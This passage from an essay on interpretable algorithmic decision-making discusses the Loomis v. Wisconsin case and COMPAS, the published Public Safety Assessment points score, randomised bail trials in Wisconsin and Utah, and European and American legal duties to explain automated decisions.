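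Chanda and colleagues reply that validation is important but not sufficient, because clinicians also need a justified basis for trusting a system. They accept the objection to highlighted regions, so their explanations name the sign as well as its location. Their results leave this reply incomplete, because trust rose but hardly depended on how certain the system was. Clinicians who could see the system's certainty gave an average trust score of 6.95 when it was high and 6.96 when it was low. If their trust had been well founded, the two scores should have differed.

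The experiment with the biased model also supports Ghassemi's side, since clinicians could not be relied on to notice a fault that the explanations showed. Someone has to find such faults before clinicians use the model. That person may still want an explanation, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they traced the failures of Covid models to markers on the X-rays.

If explanations give only the "ersatz understanding" that Boris Babic and his colleagues warned about, they should make clinicians more confident without improving their decisions. This happened in the 2024 skin cancer study and, less clearly, in the insulin study. The radiologists do not fit this pattern, since they did best with the step-by-step reasoning but found the three kinds of output about equally helpful.

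The experiments are consistent with a modest version of the claim about combined accuracy in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*. For images, explanations add perhaps one to three percentage points over the prediction alone. The experiments don't show the larger benefit people hope for, in which doctor and machine correct each other's mistakes. The neurosurgeons with maps were no more accurate than the network alone, and GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists who used it.

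## Checking and disputing an algorithmic decision

A person who is detained or refused a loan partly because of a score may want to challenge the decision. Contestability is their ability to check and dispute it. A defendant needs to confirm that the inputs are correct, see what the model leaves out, and argue against the result in front of someone who can change it.

People can contest a decision without understanding the model behind it. A defendant can prove that an arrest on their record never happened without knowing the formula, for example. Understanding the model is also not enough, since a defendant may understand a three-rule list perfectly and have nobody to appeal to. Understanding matters most when someone wants to argue that a score leaves out something important, which is hard to do without knowing what it counts.

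COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, is calculated with a secret formula. Defendants can check many of the inputs, but they cannot see how much each one affects the score and can only guess at what the formula leaves out.

### Loomis and the secret formula

Eric Loomis argued that his sentence violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures, because he could not check how COMPAS had scored him. Wisconsin's courts had already recognised a right to be sentenced on accurate information, which includes a right to review the report the judge uses.

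The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that Loomis had been able to do this. He and the judge had the same copy of the COMPAS report, which listed 21 questions with their answers. It stated, for example, that police had arrested him 12 times. He could have corrected those answers, or argued that other information showed the scores were wrong.

A defendant who checks the answers used by COMPAS can find errors in the inputs, but not badly chosen weights in the formula. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

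Secrecy also kept the two sides from agreeing on how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said it treated gender as a cause of crime. The state said COMPAS assessed men and women the same way and then compared each person with others of the same gender. The court did not settle which was true, but concluded that taking gender into account made the scores more accurate and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

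The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They also may not treat a score as the deciding factor in whether someone can safely be supervised in the community. Judges must give other reasons that are enough to support the sentence without the score. Any report with COMPAS scores must include a warning that the weights are secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about bias against minorities. At the time, the warning also had to say that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

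In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) object that such warnings do not let anyone assess how the tool worked in a particular case. They are right, because a judge who learns that a score may be biased still does not know how far to adjust it for the defendant. But Garrett and Rudin also point out that Loomis's lawyers asked for the source code instead of more useful information about how COMPAS worked and how the company had developed it.

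Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. That distinction is hard to enforce, since only the judge knows how much the score mattered. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had also refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, and she called this a mistake because "the court needed all the help it could get".

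Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. The Court declined in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, so there is no national ruling on the question.

### What a score already counts

Rudin has two practical arguments against secret or complicated scores, and both are about the people who have to use them.

A judge often knows facts that are not among the model's inputs. The crime may have been much worse than the name of the charge suggests, or the defendant may have just finished treatment for addiction. To combine such a fact with a score, the judge has to know whether the score already includes it. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know that the COMPAS score does not include the seriousness of the current crime. A judge who assumes that it does will give the crime too little weight.

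The opposite mistake is to count the same information twice, as may have happened in the Loomis case. The sentencing judge cited both Loomis's history and his risk scores, and later said that the scores had reinforced the other factors. But the scores come largely from criminal history. A court does not treat two witnesses as independent if one is repeating what the other told him, and a score built from a defendant's record similarly adds little to a judge's own reading of that record. Published weights would have let the judge see how much new information the scores added.

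Rudin's other argument is that long questionnaires invite typing errors. If staff enter 130 answers and get each one wrong 1% of the time, independently, the chance of at least one error is:

*1 − 0.99¹³⁰ = 0.73*

So almost three in four questionnaires would contain a mistake. Rudin calls the result a kind of procedural unfairness, because two identical people could get different decisions on bail or parole.

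However, the number of inputs to COMPAS is disputed. The chance falls to 22% if there are 25 inputs and to 6% if there are six. Many errors would also be too small to change the final score. Still, a defendant who finds a mistake in a COMPAS report cannot tell whether it changed the score.

### A score that anyone can add up

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a published alternative for decisions soon after arrest. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development, and dozens of American jurisdictions now use it. It takes a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, and scores the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Garrett and Rudin give the points for a new crime, as used in New Mexico:

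| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or under at arrest | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of the offence | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Failures to appear in court in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 |

A 22-year-old with a pending charge and one misdemeanour conviction gets 6 points out of 13. Suppose a court had dismissed the pending charge a month before the arrest, but nobody updated the database. The correct total is 3. A defence lawyer can find the error and show the judge, by adding up the points, that it doubled the total. If COMPAS had used the same wrong record, the lawyer could have corrected it but would have needed the company's software to learn how much it had changed the score.

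The list also shows that the current charge earns no points. Garrett and Rudin think this may surprise judges, who might give the charge far more weight than an old conviction. A judge who disagrees with the formula can consider the charge separately, without risk of counting it twice.

Even when a tool's formula is published, the steps that turn its scores into decisions still need justification. Each jurisdiction has its own framework for turning PSA scores into a recommendation, and somebody has to choose how much risk justifies asking for bail. Garrett and Rudin describe a similar problem with the tool that the US government built for federal prisoners under the First Step Act of 2018. The Act did not define low, medium or high risk, and neither the developers nor the Department of Justice justified the thresholds they chose. A prisoner could know their exact score without being given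 a reason for the cut-off that kept them from early release.

A published formula also does not guarantee that a defendant will be heard. In the Utah counties where researchers studied the PSA, judges made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. Neither the defendant nor the defence lawyer could speak before the judge decided, so they could not have pointed out an outdated charge.

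### Judges with and without the score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether the judge saw the PSA. If a case number ended in an even digit, court staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, a recommendation and the facts behind them. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed the first 1,891 cases. The judge required no cash bail in 705 of 948 cases (74.4%) with the printout and 705 of 943 (74.8%) without it.

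The totals could hide better choices about individuals. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, checked this with a slightly updated version of the data. A judge can make two kinds of mistake: requiring no bail from someone who goes on to offend, and requiring bail from someone who would not have offended anyway. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. But because the case numbers were effectively a lottery, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would not have offended. If the judge correctly releases one percentage point more of them, needless bail must have fallen by one point. Therefore:

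*change in error rate = change in (no bail, offended) − change in (no bail, did not offend)*

Every number on the right-hand side is observable. In the counts Imai and colleagues published, the share of cases with no bail and a new offence was 22.4% without the printout and 21.3% with it. The share with no bail and no new offence was 52.4% without it and 53.1% with it. The judge's error rate therefore fell by just under two percentage points, which could easily be chance in a trial of this size. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement, although the judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it.

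The PSA recommended cash bail more often than the judge required it. On its own, it would have made more mistakes, particularly by recommending bail for people who would have caused no trouble. Agreeing with it more often would therefore not necessarily have improved the judge's decisions. By sometimes overruling the score, the judge in this county was doing what the designers of such tools hope for.

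In Utah, judges were harsher than the PSA, and the score did seem to change their decisions. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial with 9,855 cases. When the PSA recommended release without bail, judges who did not see the PSA ordered it 20% of the time, and judges who saw it did so 28% of the time. Over all cases, release without bail rose from about 18% to 24%. Whether this was an improvement depends on people's values, and the more harm they think cash bail does, the better the decisions made with the PSA look.

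These trials cannot show whether openness made the difference, because they compared a published score with no score. The Utah judges might have reacted the same way to a number from a secret formula. To test this, a court could plant errors in a few practice files and give some judges only the score and others the score with its points and inputs. It could then count how many errors each group corrected.

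Other studies suggest that judges do not use scores as reformers expect. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied a Kentucky law that required judges to consider a risk assessment. The judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and over time the judges drifted back towards their old habits. In a 2020 sentencing experiment, Jennifer Skeem and colleagues gave judges invented cases. Information about risk made the judges less likely to imprison a relatively affluent defendant but more likely to imprison a poor one.

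Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran larger experiments with lay people. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), participants read short profiles of defendants and predicted whether they would offend or miss court if released. Participants who saw a risk assessment still predicted less accurately than the assessment did alone, and they could not tell how accurate their own predictions or the assessment's had been. Seeing the assessment also tended to raise their risk predictions for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants.

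In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen then tried several ways of presenting the assessment, including one with an explanation. Whichever presentation they saw, people did not rely on the assessment more when it was performing well. A third experiment, published in 2021, had 2,140 participants. Those who saw a risk assessment became more sensitive to differences in risk when deciding whom to detain, which slightly widened the racial gap in detention.

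Online participants have no training and no defendant in front of them, so judges may do better. But doctors who saw an explanation also did not reliably catch a model's mistakes. Defence lawyers differ because their job is to look for mistakes, but none of these experiments tested them. If openness helps defendants, it may do so mainly through their lawyers.

### What European law requires

Doshi-Velez and Kim expected the European General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to require explanations. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects. When a company makes such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, that person can contest it, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

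Rudin complained that it was unclear whether this information had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered much of her question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. The court ruled that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It said that a complex formula would not be enough, but that it might be sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

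The GDPR does not require an inherently interpretable model. A bank could keep a neural network and explain each refusal with a true counterfactual. But an approximate explanation that attributed a refusal to the wrong input would not describe the procedure actually applied, so an explanation's faithfulness to the model now matters legally. A company using a points score could easily meet the standard by explaining the score in plain words, but not by just sending the customer the equation.

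A separate directive, rather than the GDPR, covers the police and criminal courts. Article 22 of the GDPR also does not apply when a doctor or official really makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice closed one loophole in 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

The EU's AI Act covers more of these cases. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by an organisation's decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

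Neither article clearly requires a model that people can follow. Writing about a draft of the Act, Garrett and Rudin hoped that regulators would read "able to interpret" as requiring the factors used in the particular case, not just a post-hoc explanation. Article 86 also leaves out most diagnostic software, which counts as high-risk because it is a medical device. The article covers only a list of uses, which includes emergency triage.

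Hospitals and courts also have more time to prepare than the original Act gave them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### What American law requires

The United States has no general right to an explanation of this kind, but federal law gives developers of medical software a reason to let clinicians check its advice. Some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely mainly on them. Food and Drug Administration guidance, revised in January 2026, explains how developers can meet this condition, for example with a plain-language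 account of the software's logic, the data behind it and how well it performed in testing.

A black box that fails this test can still reach the market as a regulated device, so the rule encourages developers to make their software's advice reviewable without forbidding opaque models. Software that analyses medical images is a device no matter how well its output is explained. The rule protects the clinician's ability to check the advice but gives the patient no right to do so.

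A proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would hold machine-generated evidence to the reliability standards for expert witnesses when a party presents it without an expert. The federal judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and comments closed in February 2026. On the usual timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

The rule would do little for someone like Loomis. He was in a state court, and the rules of evidence do not generally apply at sentencing. Even at a trial, the rule would require the software's method to be reliable, and a company might show that with accuracy tests and no readable model.

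State laws on facial recognition have a similar limit. Garrett and Rudin praise a Washington statute that requires agencies to tell defendants when they have used the technology and to publish reports on how it processes data. But the statute permits black-box models, so a defendant can learn that software picked out their face without learning why.

### Two mandates and a right to a glass box

Rudin proposes two possible laws. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A company that sold one anyway might be guilty of something like false advertising. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

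The stricter law depends on what "equally well" means. If a readable model is slightly less accurate, as with the hospital's two pneumonia models, a regulator would have to decide whether ten more missed patients a year justify allowing the black box. The law also gives a company no reason to look for a readable alternative to its own product. The weaker law leaves the choice to the hospital or court and gives it the numbers it needs to choose, but a company could build a poor interpretable model for the comparison. Rudin expects the fear of criticism to discourage this, but independent researchers could expose it only if they had the data.

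Garrett and Rudin want a right to a "glass box", their term for an interpretable model, in criminal cases. They think the US Constitution already supports this right through due process and the right to confront witnesses, but that courts enforce those protections too unevenly for them to be enough. They therefore also want legislation requiring courts and police to use validated, interpretable models unless the government shows something like a compelling interest in a black box. Grounds for an exception might include evidence of much better performance or reasons of national security.

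Their case relies on the claim that black boxes have no real advantage in criminal justice. The evidence supports this for risk scores, where simple formulas have matched COMPAS. The claim is much less clearly true for facial recognition, where the input is an image. But the proposal is a presumption and not a ban, so it could still work even if the claim is wrong about some technologies. The government would have to produce the evidence, which a defendant in custody is in no position to do.

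### Trade secrets, gaming and innovation

Companies object that publishing a model destroys its value. A Pennsylvania court accepted this in a case about software that analyses mixtures of DNA, reasoning that nobody could sell the program if it were available for free. One reply is that a defendant can check a model without the company publishing it. A New Jersey court ordered the disclosure of similar software under a protective order, which lets defence experts examine the code but not share it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company could likewise show its trade secrets to a court or regulator, which would decide how much the customer should see.

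Such inspections have found faults. After a federal judge ordered New York City to disclose the code of its own DNA program, experts found serious flaws and the city stopped using it. In New Jersey, an outside review of a breathalyser's code found significant errors. The owners of both programs had kept the code secret, so these reviews are good evidence for disclosure, but they are weaker evidence about models that remain incomprehensible after disclosure.

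Inspection under seal also requires an expert for each case, and many defendants cannot afford one. A defendant does not need an expert to check a PSA score, because the scoring rules are published and anyone can add up the points.

A second objection is that people will game a model once they know how it works. Rudin replies that a model people can game was probably badly designed. If a credit score is well designed, people who try to raise it should end up more creditworthy. This reply is too optimistic when a model relies on answers that nobody verifies. A defendant who knew that COMPAS gave points for having criminal friends could simply deny having any. But it is a good reply for a score like the PSA, because nobody can change their age or past convictions after an arrest. Courts that worry about gaming could therefore drop questions that depend on the defendant's honesty and publish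 the formula.

One objection is that companies will stop developing tools they cannot sell. Rudin admits that her stricter mandate could drive companies away if lawmakers applied it too broadly. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and then releasing the model to the public. A foundation paid for the PSA, which is widely used, and Garrett and Rudin list other scores that researchers have built, including one that helps police forecast domestic violence. Such funding works for formulas with a few inputs, but it is less likely to cover a system that reads mammograms, which needs far more data and testing.

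Rudin also argues that secrecy gives companies the wrong incentives. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a typing error in a complicated score, while the company that designed the questionnaire loses nothing. If the model were public, the prisoner could find the error, though the company would still lose nothing by it.

Some critics think this debate is too narrow. In *Opening the Black Box*, an essay on race, technology and incarceration, Eaglin cautions against concentrating on reforming particular technologies. A county could adopt a perfectly readable score and still jail people because they cannot afford bail. Garrett and Rudin's position is compatible with this view, since they claim only that any AI courts use should be open to challenge, not that courts should use AI.
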